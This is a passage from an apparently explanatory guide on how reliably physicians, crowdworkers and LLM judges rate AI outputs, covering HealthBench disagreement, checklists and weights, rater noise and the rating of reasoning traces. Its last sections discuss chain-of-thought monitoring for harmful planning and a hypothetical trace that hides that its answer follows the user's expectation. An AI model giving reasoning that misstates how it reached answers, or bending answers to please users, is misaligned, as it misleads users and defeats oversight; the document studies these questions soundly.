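HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, includes yes-or-no judgements from physicians, who read a conversation and a model's response and said whether the response met a particular criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, which covered 34 shared criteria and 29,511 cases. A case is one response judged against one criterion, and 94% of the cases had exactly two judgements. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

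Agreement on 77.5% of cases sounds high, but physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two judgements drawn at random from the whole pool would differ with probability

2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4%.

Chance-corrected agreement is therefore roughly 1 − 0.225/0.354 = 0.36. Some cases had more than two physicians, which makes a split more likely. Using the rate at which pairs of physicians disagreed (22.0%) instead gives 0.38. Both figures assume all the physicians have the same pass rate and treat the criteria as one pool.

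*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar raw agreement with more specific criteria. Each of its Chinese medical cases has 30 yes-or-no criteria, many of which name particular drugs, doses or test results. Two groups of physicians made 82,500 paired decisions about whether responses from 11 models met these criteria. Their agreement, measured by macro-F1, averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 across models. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for how well the groups' "met" decisions overlap and one for their "not met" decisions. It is close to the rate of exact agreement here because both answers were about equally common, with the two groups judging 51% and 54% of criteria met.

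With chance agreement at about 50%, the average agreement implies a kappa of roughly 0.54, well above the estimate for HealthBench. Yet physicians in both studies gave matching answers about 77% of the time. The kappas differ because physicians said yes at different rates in the two studies, so they don't show that the more specific criteria were easier to judge.

Missing information seems to be one cause of the disagreement in HealthBench. Physicians also labelled 8,526 cases by whether the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, or whether the medical question itself was uncertain. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty (odds ratio 2.55). When the only uncertainty was medical, they disagreed on 13.4% of cases (odds ratio 1.01).

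This makes sense because physicians can agree that a response handles an uncertain diagnosis well, but if they don't know whether the patient is pregnant, they may make different assumptions about what the response should have said. The result suggests that a designer should add the missing facts before changing the rating scale. However, Borgohain and Mariathas compared different conversations, so they didn't test whether adding facts to the same conversation reduces disagreement. These labels also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

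### How much of the variation is disagreement?

Borgohain and Mariathas also attributed 15.8% of the variation in the physicians' yes-or-no answers to the criterion and 2.4% to the physician. They treat the remaining 81.8% as noise in how physicians judge particular cases, and conclude that limits on agreement are largely structural.

The residual doesn't support that conclusion, because the statistical model has no term for the individual case. Suppose the criterion is "advises the patient to seek emergency care" and every physician agrees that one response meets it and another doesn't. The criterion is the same for both responses, and the physicians are equally strict, so the difference goes into the residual. Most of the variation would end up there even if physicians never disagreed.

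The published figures allow a rough correction. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the variance within pairs of judgements is half their disagreement rate. Physician pairs disagreed 22.0% of the time, so the variance is 0.110. Differences in physicians' overall leniency account for 0.004 of that, leaving about 0.106. The residual variance is 0.148, so the other 0.042 must come from differences between cases that physicians agreed on.

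| Source of variation | Published analysis | Rough correction |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Physician's overall leniency | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Agreed differences between cases | In the residual | About 23% |
| Other disagreement | In the residual | About 59% |
| Residual | 81.8% | Split into the two rows above |

This correction is approximate because it combines an average over cases with variances calculated from individual judgements. Even after the correction, there is plenty of disagreement, with a single-rater ICC of only about 0.28 for responses judged on the same criterion. The pooled figure is higher, at 0.36 to 0.38, because part of the pooled agreement comes from some criteria being easier to meet than others.

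Differences in leniency account for only a small share of the physicians' disagreement, which is encouraging for binary criteria. Removing the votes of seven outlier physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Most disagreements concern particular cases, so training physicians to be equally strict would probably do little to reduce them.

### A yes-or-no question can still be vague

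A yes-or-no question can still be vague. For the lease reply, "Does the answer explain the tenant's options well?" is nearly as vague as asking whether the reply is helpful, whereas "Does the answer give the notice period?" is narrow.

*Autorubric* (2026), which describes a framework for scoring outputs with LLM judges, reports that agreement on yes-or-no questions varied with what they asked about. The judges checked AI-written research answers against 931 yes-or-no criteria and agreed on 78.5% of the decisions, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of criteria about critical analysis, but on 14 to 15% of criteria about listing items or going into depth.

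Poor wording can make even a factual question hard to answer. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models' answers with those of human experts on a 21-item checklist for how well research papers report their statistical methods. On the worst question, the models agreed with the experts only about 10% of the time on average, far less than coin flips would. The experts and models probably understood that question differently.

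The researchers then rewrote the items that caused trouble. They replaced vague terms with things a reader could observe in the paper, and removed follow-up questions that applied only under certain conditions. They also split questions that asked two things at once, such as "Were confounders identified and controlled for?" Neither yes nor no is right for a paper that identified confounders but didn't control for them. The changes improved both exact and chance-corrected agreement.

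Better agreement between a model and an expert doesn't prove that two experts would agree more, but the same faults can confuse people. A designer can look for them in a small trial by checking which items raters disagree about and asking why. Simply deleting those items is risky, because a checklist of only the questions that everyone answers the same way may have lost the parts of the quality that require judgement.

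### What a checklist leaves out

In *EuroExec* (2026), human evaluators scored AI answers about executive business decisions with a rubric and a checklist, and also ranked the answers by preference. Different evaluators' checklist scores correlated at 0.52, compared with 0.29 for their rubric scores. However, the preference rankings were closer to the rubric rankings than to the checklist rankings.

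One explanation is that the checklist was more reliable but missed things the evaluators cared about. Another is that an evaluator's rubric scores and preferences both reflect her own tastes, so they would match even if nobody else shared those tastes. A better test would be to check whether one evaluator's checklist scores predict other evaluators' preferences more accurately than her rubric scores do.

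A checklist can also include more criteria than a good answer needs to meet. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to write their own answers to 285 of the cases, and other physicians scored them. On average, these answers met only 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. The 11 AI models met between 40% and 52% of the criteria on the full benchmark, even though the LLM judge that scored them was stricter than the physicians. It seems unlikely that all the models give better medical advice than physicians. A physician may leave out points that aren't urgent and so meet fewer criteria than a model that covers everything. The checklist measures how much an answer covers, but a shorter answer may serve the patient better.

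A list of separate questions can also miss problems with the answer as a whole. Each paragraph of a reply to the tenant could be correct, but the first might tell her to leave in March and the last to wait until June. Unless one of the questions is about contradictions, the reply gets full marks. Lee and colleagues point out that half of a long text may be clear and the other half confusing, so "Is the text clear?" has no good yes-or-no answer. They also found that strict yes-or-no questions gave uniformly low scores to some poor replies, so the scores couldn't separate bad replies from terrible ones.

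### Weights bring judgement back

Someone has to decide how much each item on a checklist counts. Suppose the lease checklist asks whether a reply cites the right clause, gives the right notice period, explains correctly how to give notice, mentions the deposit and stays under 100 words. The original reply cites the clause, gives the period and is short. A longer reply, over the word limit, cites the clause, gives the period and explains how to give notice, but doesn't mention the deposit. If every item counts equally, both replies score 3 out of 5.

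If the designer gives five points to explaining how to give notice and one point to each of the others, the longer reply wins 7 to 3. If she gives the five points to brevity instead, the original reply wins by the same score. Raters who agree on all five questions could still disagree about which reply is more helpful, but with a checklist the designer decides that when she assigns the points.

Equal weights are also a choice. In ClinConsensus, missing a dangerous drug interaction costs the same as missing a minor point about communication. The models met 60% of the generic criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 39% of those about the clinical content of a case. Zheng and colleagues therefore give no credit to answers that meet fewer than 10 criteria. With a threshold of *k* and *N* criteria, an answer that meets *s* of them receives

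max(0, s − k + 1) / (N − k + 1).

An answer that meets 9 of 30 criteria scores 0 instead of 30%, and one that meets 15 scores 29% instead of 50%. This reduces the reward for meeting a few easy criteria. But an answer above the threshold still loses no more for omitting the one warning that matters than for missing any other criterion.

In *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of AI research reports, experts give each criterion a weight from −5 to 5. Negative weights penalise faults, and weights of ±4 or ±5 mark mandatory criteria. The paper also proposes a third grade for criteria that a report partly meets, which brings back the middle option that binary questions were meant to remove.

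A designer could try to learn the weights from human ratings instead. Lee and colleagues did this using a fifth of their summary data. Correlation with people's ratings rose for two of the 12 AI judges and fell for the other ten, mostly by small amounts. Learned weights also reproduce the preferences of whoever gave the original ratings, so the designer still has to decide whose judgement counts.

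Some designers use a checklist and broad ratings together. The benchmark in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) has yes-or-no checks specific to each task and five broader criteria that experts score. It combines them into a single score from 0 to 100, which again requires choosing weights. A developer should also look at the two parts separately, because the combined score could stay the same when a new model passes more checks but gets lower expert ratings. Such a model may be including more of the required facts while making less sense of them.

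## Do raters agree with themselves, and is disagreement always error?

People who rate the same text twice, a few weeks apart, often give different answers. Some disagreement between raters would therefore remain even if they all had the same standards. The rest comes from lasting differences between people. Some of these differences are mistakes, but a question about a vague quality can also have more than one defensible answer.

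### Leniency, patterns and occasions

In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide unwanted variation in judgements into three parts. Level noise comes from some raters being consistently more lenient or severe than others. Stable pattern noise comes from a rater's own lasting responses to particular cases, such as a preference for short answers. Occasion noise is variation in the same rater's judgements at different times, perhaps because the rater is tired or has just read a very bad answer.

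Suppose two raters, Asha and Ben, score three replies to the tenant from 0 to 10, then score them again two weeks later.

| Reply | Asha, first time | Asha, second time | Ben, first time | Ben, second time | Asha's average | Ben's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Long | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Full of caveats | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Asha's scores average 7 and Ben's average 5, so she is two points more lenient. She is four points above him on the short reply and level with him on the long one, and this variation around the two-point average is pattern noise. Asha's score for the long reply and Ben's for the short one changed, which is occasion noise.

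With only the first round of scores, a developer would see that Asha gave the long reply a lower score than Ben did, although she is usually more generous. The developer couldn't tell whether she dislikes long replies or was having a bad afternoon.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) has the same limitation, because when each rater scores each output once, its error term combines pattern noise and occasion noise. Having raters score each output twice separates the two, because the occasion variance is half the average squared change between a rater's two scores. Here two of the six scores changed by two points, so the occasion variance is 0.67. The error variance in either round alone is 2.17, so occasion noise makes up a little under a third of it.

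If *k* raters each score an output *m* times, the noise variance of the average is

(V_level + V_pattern) / k + V_occasion / (k × m).

Money for more ratings should usually go on new raters, because adding raters reduces every term, while repeat ratings by the same people reduce only the last. A small sample should still be rated again by the same people to find out where the disagreement comes from.

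### How often people change their answers

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers answer 200 questions, 50 from each of four language tasks, and answer them again two weeks later. The table shows how often a rater gave the same answer both times, and how often two raters agreed.

| Task | Same rater, two weeks apart | Two different raters |
|---|---|---|
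| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| What sentiment does it express? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does the phrase refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Overall | 74.2% | 66.7% |

Even the most consistent rater repeated only 81.5% of their answers, and the least consistent repeated 67.5%, so a few careless people can't explain the inconsistency. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) found almost the same rate, 74.5%, when people labelled hate speech.

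Occasion noise seems to account for most of the disagreement in the table. Raters contradicted themselves 25.8% of the time, and two people with identical habits would disagree with each other just as often. Different raters disagreed 33.3% of the time, so about three-quarters of that disagreement would remain even without lasting differences between people. The share due to occasion noise ranges from 66% for judging whether one sentence follows from another to 85% for judging sentiment. If raters remembered some of their first answers, the true shares are higher. However, the researchers chose items that earlier raters had disagreed about, and people probably contradict themselves less on ordinary items.

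Raters are much more consistent when the task has firm rules. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents and made the same decision over 99% of the time when the same wording came up again weeks or months later. The paper treats this as an upper bound, because formulaic phrases are the easiest to label consistently.

At the other extreme, *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports on an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "contact" or "disruption". The expert did this three times for each myth, between five weeks and ten months apart. Kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. In two of the myths, the expert tended to use the same labels in much the same order but start them one step earlier or later. The study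 covers only one reader, but unfamiliarity with the labels can't explain the disagreement, since the expert had devised them. The labels had names but no definitions, so what each one covered may have shifted between readings.

Researchers rarely check whether raters agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported intra-rater reliability. Fifteen of those didn't make clear how long raters waited before rating the same items again, and most of the others collected the repeat ratings in the same session. The two papers that compared different intervals both found that consistency fell as the interval grew, so same-session figures probably overstate how consistent raters are.

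LLM judges also disagree with themselves. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models judge whether summaries were consistent with their sources, running each model three times. Alpha between a model's own runs was 0.33 for one model, 0.63 for another and 0.79 for the third. Developers can remove this variation by making a model always give its most probable verdict, but that made the judges slightly less accurate than an average single run, and one to three percentage points less accurate than a majority vote over three runs.

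### Steady raters who disagree

Raters in a more recent study showed the opposite pattern, closely repeating their own ratings but disagreeing with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate how similar two chatbot responses were, from 1 to 5. They rated overall similarity first and, a day later, rated the same pairs separately for meaning and for form, which covers layout, sentence structure and style. Three people rated each of 90 pairs, and each person saw three pairs a second time with the two responses swapped.

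| Similarity of | Alpha between raters | Different raters within one point | Average change on repeat | Exact repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 0.61 | 84.1% | 0.25 points | 18 of 24 |
| Overall | 0.37 | 78.1% | 0.33 points | 16 of 24 |
| Meaning | 0.33 | 81.5% | 0.21 points | 19 of 24 |

An average change in points can't be compared directly with an alpha, so a fairer comparison is how often two ratings of the same pair differed by more than a point. Different raters differed by that much in 16 to 22% of comparisons, but raters never differed that much from their own earlier ratings in 72 repeats. If raters disagreed with themselves as often as with each other, and the repeats were independent, the chance of 24 repeats all staying within a point would be less than 2%.

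So the raters' standards probably did differ, but the repeats are a weak test of how steady those standards are. Each person repeated only three pairs. A score of 19 out of 24 is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 91%, so we can't conclude from the data that people were steadier on meaning than on form. The repeats were also in the same questionnaire, some only a dozen or so items after the original, so people could have remembered them even though the responses were swapped. People were much less steady when Tang and colleagues retested summary ratings after a week.

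Raters could disagree about meaning even if each is consistent over time. Suppose two replies both tell the tenant that she can leave early, but one relies on clause 9 and the other on getting the landlord's consent. A rater who compares the advice might give the pair a 4, while one who compares the reasons might give it a 2, and each could give the same score next month. For overall similarity, raters also had to decide how much weight to give meaning relative to form. The instructions mentioned both but told raters to give a general impression instead of rating and averaging the parts.

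Form may have had a higher alpha because raters could see at a glance whether both responses used lists, the textual feature most closely related to their form scores. But the researchers had edited some of the pairs to make them vary more in form, which tends to raise alpha. The gap between 0.61 and 0.33 therefore overstates how much easier it is to agree on form, if it is easier at all.

### When more than one answer is right

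Two raters who hold the same view can also give different answers if they find both answers reasonable but the question allows only one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* therefore recommends letting raters mark every answer they could defend.

Suppose a hundred people judge whether two replies to the tenant are helpful, and those who find both answers reasonable split evenly when they have to choose.

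| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" is reasonable | 45 people | 60 people |
| Only "no" is reasonable | 25 people | 40 people |
| Both are reasonable | 30 people | 0 people |
| "Yes" when forced to choose | 60 people | 60 people |
| Mark "yes" when free to mark both | 75 people | 60 people |
| Mark "no" when free to mark both | 55 people | 40 people |

Replies A and B received identical forced-choice ratings. But if a developer's policy is to hold back any reply that at least half of raters could reasonably call unhelpful, she should hold back A and release B. She can apply that policy only if raters could mark both answers for the same reply.

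On a yes-or-no question, a "maybe" option that means "both" lets raters give both answers. A five-point scale has 31 possible combinations of points, so letting raters tick several points is simpler than adding an option for each combination. Someone torn between a 3 and a 4 would tick both. This may take more thought than choosing one, and so cost more per rating.

Forced choices also distort comparisons between people and LLM judges. A judge could accept both "yes" and "no" as reasonable for exactly the same replies as people do, but always choose "no" where people choose "yes". It would then appear to be wrong about all of those replies. Another judge could match people's forced choices but differ considerably from them on which answers are defensible.

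Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this affects the choice of a judge. They picked judges by various measures of agreement with people, then checked how well each choice reproduced people's decisions about which outputs to block and their estimates of how common a property was. In the version with eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices about toxicity, but it matched their blocking decisions 30% less well than Mistral Small, which ranked seventh on forced choices. Judges chosen by comparing the share of raters who would mark each answer did better. Collecting both kinds of rating for only 100 items worked nearly as well as having them for the whole set.

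However, the people in these datasets had been asked for a single answer, not for every answer they found defensible. The researchers therefore simulated the missing answers by assuming various probabilities that someone who gave the unfavourable answer would also have accepted the favourable one. Until that probability reached about 20 to 30%, the best measure based on forced choices did almost as well as the new one. That forced-choice measure compares the full spread of people's answers with the judge's, instead of only the most common answers.

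Raters may not often want to give a second answer. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), people judged whether one sentence follows from another and could mark several labels. They marked only one in 83% of responses, and the paper concludes that much of the variation came from differences between individuals who were each fairly sure of their answer. People may well be more torn about helpfulness than about logic, but letting them mark several answers may still not remove most disagreement.

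Raters can also give the same label but understand the text differently. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found this in about 13% of the same dataset. A short written reason would reveal these differences, unlike a forced choice or a set of ticks.

### Drift, training and worked examples

Drift is a gradual change in a rater's standard during a job. A developer can look for it by having raters score the same items before and after the main batch of work, as in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026). If a rater's scores mostly move in one direction, the standard has probably shifted, while changes in both directions look more like occasion noise. A shift isn't necessarily bad, since a rater who has read 500 answers may have learned to spot problems she missed at the start. But it makes early and late scores hard to compare, so the developer should mix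 outputs from different systems throughout the job instead of having raters score one system at a time.

Changing the raters can be more disruptive. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two experienced ones and marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the other two. All three agreed on only 39% of items in that round, compared with 66% over all rounds. If those percentages describe the same items, the new annotator must have disagreed with each of the others on at least 37% of them, even if all three ranked the items identically from least to most stigmatising. A short trial batch would have shown, before the real work began, that they drew the line in different places.

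Discussion and practice can increase agreement among raters. Haldar and Hockenmaier note that kappa among the experts who rated summaries for the SummEval benchmark rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. But experts who see each other's scores can converge without judging any better. A more convincing test would have trained and untrained raters score new outputs independently.

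Worked examples, often called anchors, show raters what each point on a scale looks like. For the lease question, a 3 might be a reply that gives the right clause and notice period but leaves out the deposit. Anchors should help most with differences in leniency, since all raters compare answers with the same examples. They help less when an answer fails in a way no example covers.

Qiu and colleagues defined all five points of their similarity scale and gave three worked examples in each round, yet alpha for meaning was only 0.33. Raters can therefore disagree a lot even when a scale is well described. The examples may still have helped, but every rater got them, so we can't tell whether alpha would have been lower without them.

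### Tighten the instructions or keep the disagreement?

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues suggest diagnosing disagreement by looking at both kinds of reliability together.

| | Raters disagree with each other | Raters agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Raters repeat their own answers | Different but possibly valid perspectives | A straightforward question |
| Raters change their own answers | An ambiguous or difficult question, or careless work | Rare: luck, shared errors or a change in values |

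The idea is sensible, but its first test did not support it. Two researchers read the items and classified each as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous. They often disagreed, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, and their final classifications were not significantly related to how consistently people had answered. The table is a reasonable starting point for investigating a whole task, but it is not a reliable way to explain why raters split over a particular output.

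Asking raters for their reasons is more direct. A rater who misread the lease made an error and will probably correct it. If the raters had different tenants in mind, neither made an error, and the developer has to say which tenant she means.

Tightening the instructions is right when the developer knows which standard she wants but hasn't stated it. For example, a company may have decided that every reply about ending a lease must say how to give notice, so raters' own opinions about that don't matter. Tightening is also right when raters lack a fact they need, as the physicians in HealthBench seemed to when a conversation left out context. *Annotator Reliability Through In-Context Learning* cites work by Röttger and colleagues showing that how much raters disagree depends on whether the instructions ask for their own view or prescribe one.

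Keeping the full distribution of answers is right when the developer wants to know how different people would react. If 60% of tenants find a blunt reply helpful and 40% find it useless, an instruction that makes every rater say "helpful" would hide a problem for 40% of users. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues more generally that such variation is information and that discarding it harms training data, models and evaluations.

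That case is weaker when the variation is mostly occasion noise. If raters split 60–40, asking them again can show whether they are in two firm camps or all unsure. People in firm camps would nearly all repeat their answers, while people who were all unsure and said yes 60% of the time would repeat them only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A developer might offer two styles of reply to suit two camps, but doing so would achieve nothing if everyone were unsure.

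Estimating the distribution of opinion also takes far more raters than most projects hire. If 60% of people would say yes to a reply, the majority of a three-person panel will say no 35% of the time, and all three will agree 28% of the time. Even with ten raters, the margin of error on the share of yeses is about plus or minus 30 percentage points. With a small budget, it makes more sense to estimate the spread of opinion for a whole system, or for a few important outputs, than for every reply.

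## Can people reliably rate a model's reasoning?

People can judge fairly reliably whether a model's answer follows from its stated reasoning, but they can't tell by reading whether that reasoning reflects how the model produced the answer, even when they agree with one another. Papers use "faithfulness" for both properties, so a developer who sees a high agreement figure should check which one the raters judged.

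### One trace, four questions

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Suppose a lease lets a tenant leave once she has lived in the flat for six months, if she gives two months' written notice. She moved in on 1 January. On 1 June she asks a chatbot, "I can leave on 1 August, can't I?" The model writes this trace and answers yes:

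1. The lease lets her leave after six months, with two months' written notice.
2. She moved in on 1 January, so the six months end on 1 July.
3. Two months' notice from 1 June ends on 1 August.
4. 1 August is after 1 July, so she can leave then.

The answer is right and the trace is easy to follow. But suppose the developer changes the move-in date to 1 May, which should make the answer no, and the model still answers yes. She then restores the date and rewords the question as "I can't leave on 1 August, can I?", and the model answers no. If most of her tests turn out this way, the answer depends on what the tenant seems to expect, and the trace is unfaithful because it mentions only the dates.

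| Question | Format that fits | Does a reader have the evidence? | Result for this trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is each step correct? | Yes or no for each step, perhaps with a middle option | Yes, with the lease and enough expertise | 4 of 4 correct |
| Do the steps support the answer? | Yes or no, or a graded scale for how much is missing | Yes, in the trace itself | Yes |
| Can a reader follow the steps? | A graded scale with a description of each point | Yes, for readers like her | Top score |
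| Do the steps reflect how the model produced the answer? | A percentage from many experiments | No | Low, though most readers would probably say yes |

Reasoning can also be wrong but faithful, for example when the model relied on a miscounted date and the trace shows the miscount.

### Is each step correct?

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) describes PRM800K, an influential OpenAI dataset for which people labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 AI-written solutions to maths problems as positive, negative or neutral. The labellers knew the right final answer but didn't see a reference solution.

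The researchers included the neutral label so that they could decide later how to treat ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading step or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. But their appendix defines a neutral step as one that is correct, reasonable and easy to check but makes no progress. By that definition, "Let me break this down" is neutral though it isn't ambiguous, and a subtly misleading step would probably be negative. A designer who cares about both correctness and progress would do better to ask about them separately.

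Whether neutral steps counted as positive or negative made little difference in this case. The researchers trained a model on the labels and used it to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. It picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time when neutral steps counted as positive and 77.4% when they counted as negative, a difference of four problems.

Lightman and colleagues don't report how often two labellers agreed with each other. They did require labellers to match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions before the main phase.

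*VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step labels beyond maths, has a similar middle label for correct steps that add little. But it also gives the worst label to any step that takes extensive effort to check, so a correct step can count as bad.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked experts to identify only the first wrong step, if there was one. Later steps are hard to label because they can apply valid rules to a wrong number. Three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics checked each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. The table shows how often the first three agreed, and how many solutions with the right final answer contained a wrong step.

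| Source of problems | First three agreed: solutions with an error | First three agreed: solutions without an error | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

These agreement rates leave out the roughly 30% of solutions that the researchers discarded because no three experts agreed. If those count as disagreements, the first three experts agreed on only about 46% of all solutions. This is still far above chance, since a nine-step solution has ten possible answers. But the disagreement shows that step correctness is hard to judge even in mathematics, where most disputes should have a right answer. The experts were so hesitant that the researchers gave them reference solutions.

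A correct final answer is not a reliable sign of sound reasoning. On the hardest problems, more than half of the solutions that reached the right answer had a faulty step (last column).

Some papers report higher agreement about which steps are wrong, but they used easier or filtered traces. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), two people agreed on the position of errors in over 95% of 200 traces about audio recordings. The researchers drew those traces from ones where two language models already agreed about every step. *LSR-Ben* (2026) had three annotators look for the first wrong step in traces on science and logic problems. All three agreed on 72 to 92% of the published traces, depending on the subject. However, annotators who disagreed saw one another's labels and arguments in up to two further rounds, and the researchers discarded about 15% of the traces.

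### Does the answer follow from the steps?

Raters agree more when they only have to check whether the answer matches the reasoning. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) tested this on models that take images as well as text. Three people from a group of eight judged each of its 600 examples, and all three agreed on 92.3% of them, so any two raters agreed about 95% of the time. Kappa would be about 0.90 if half the answers contradicted their reasoning and about 0.72 if a tenth did.

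The paper calls this property reasoning-answer faithfulness. The tenant's trace would pass, because its steps lead to "yes". Raters can agree so well because they need only the text, so their agreement can't show that the model relied on the written steps.

### Can a reader follow it?

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score two properties of reasoning traces that matter to someone checking whether a model is planning something harmful. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the model's answer. Both are scored from 0 to 4, with a description of each point.

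| Score | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unintelligible, or in a different language from the question | None of the necessary steps |
| 1 | Mostly unintelligible | Just a few of the steps |
| 2 | Some parts make sense and others don't | Some steps, with several important ones missing |
| 3 | Mostly clear, with occasional difficult phrases | Most of the steps |
| 4 | Completely clear | All of the steps |

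The instructions include worked examples about the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A full derivation in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage if the question was in English. "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it doesn't show where the 25 came from.

Another example shows how much coverage differs from faithfulness. In the trace, the model correctly derives 5, rejects it in favour of an invented "Newton's law of triangles", calculates 2.92 and then answers 5 anyway. The trace scores 4 on both scales because it contains the reasoning that leads to 5 and a person can follow it. Scoring it this way makes sense for someone looking for incriminating reasoning, which is just as visible if the trace later contradicts it.

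The rater is a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which estimates what a person could follow. To check it, the researchers took a trace that a person had judged perfect, damaged it by hand in various ways, and revised the model's instructions until its scores matched the ones they expected. They then scrambled or shortened many other traces and confirmed that the scores fell. These checks show that the model can detect serious damage, but not how closely its scores match people's on ordinary traces, because the researchers didn't compare its scores with those of a panel of human raters.

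Emmons and colleagues tested five models, which scored between 95% and 99.9% of the maximum on difficult problems that the models had solved. Scores this close to the maximum are of little use for ranking models, but a drop could warn that a future model's reasoning had become harder to read. Emmons and colleagues advise against training models on the scores.

Other scales combine readability with the quality of the reasoning. *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision* (2025) had two specialists rate the readability of 100 traces of each type from 0 to 5. A trace with redundant steps, unclear phrases or minor inconsistencies gets a 3. A reader who sees a 3 can't tell whether the trace was hard to follow or easy to follow but slightly wrong.

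A designer could also test whether readers understand a trace instead of asking them. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a weaker model the start of a trace and checks whether it can finish the problem. The same test would work with people. It would take more work than a rating, but readers who only felt they had understood would fail it.

### Rating reasoning as a whole

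Broad scores for the quality of reasoning are less reliable, at least for single traces. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two researchers with chemistry expertise scored 60 traces in which models planned experiments. The rank correlation between their scores for single traces was 0.43 for designing experiments that could distinguish between hypotheses and 0.68 for reasoning about predictions. Agreement was higher when each model's scores were averaged over three traces.

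*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) uses an LLM judge to score traces from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. In a check with ten human annotators and 500 samples, 78% of scores were within one point and the rank correlation was 0.73. The percentage means little by itself, since two raters picking at random from 3, 4 and 5 would also be within one point 78% of the time. The correlation is better evidence that the scores contain information.

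But the scores for faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, so the judge was in effect giving nearly the same score three times. The paper defines faithfulness as internal consistency without hidden shortcuts. A judge with only the text can notice inconsistency but not a shortcut the text leaves out, so it isn't surprising that the faithfulness score adds so little to the other two.

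People can also compare reasoning traces instead of rating each one. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), annotators compared two legal reasoning traces for each of 500 queries and chose the better one or a tie, once for helpfulness and once for factual correctness. An LLM judge matched their combined verdicts 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. Two individual annotators may well have agreed with each other less than this.

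Clearer labels help only if the traces contain enough for raters to judge. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) had people label traces from reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length, and from ordinary models. Revising the labels raised kappa from 0.29 to 0.48 for the reasoning models, but only from 0.15 to 0.19 for the ordinary ones. These figures are rough because there were only 34 traces from each model.

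Narrow questions seem to work better here too. The two evaluators in *MiraMind* (2025) agreed on 83 to 92% of judgements (not corrected for chance) about 100 traces on mental health, depending on which of four properties they were judging. They had more trouble deciding whether each step was adequate, because a step that one considered necessary could seem like padding to the other. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) goes further and asks its seven lawyers only whether a trace covers a particular legal issue and reaches the right conclusion on it, not for an overall opinion. Like any checklist, this could miss problems with the trace as a whole.

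### Why reading can't establish faithfulness

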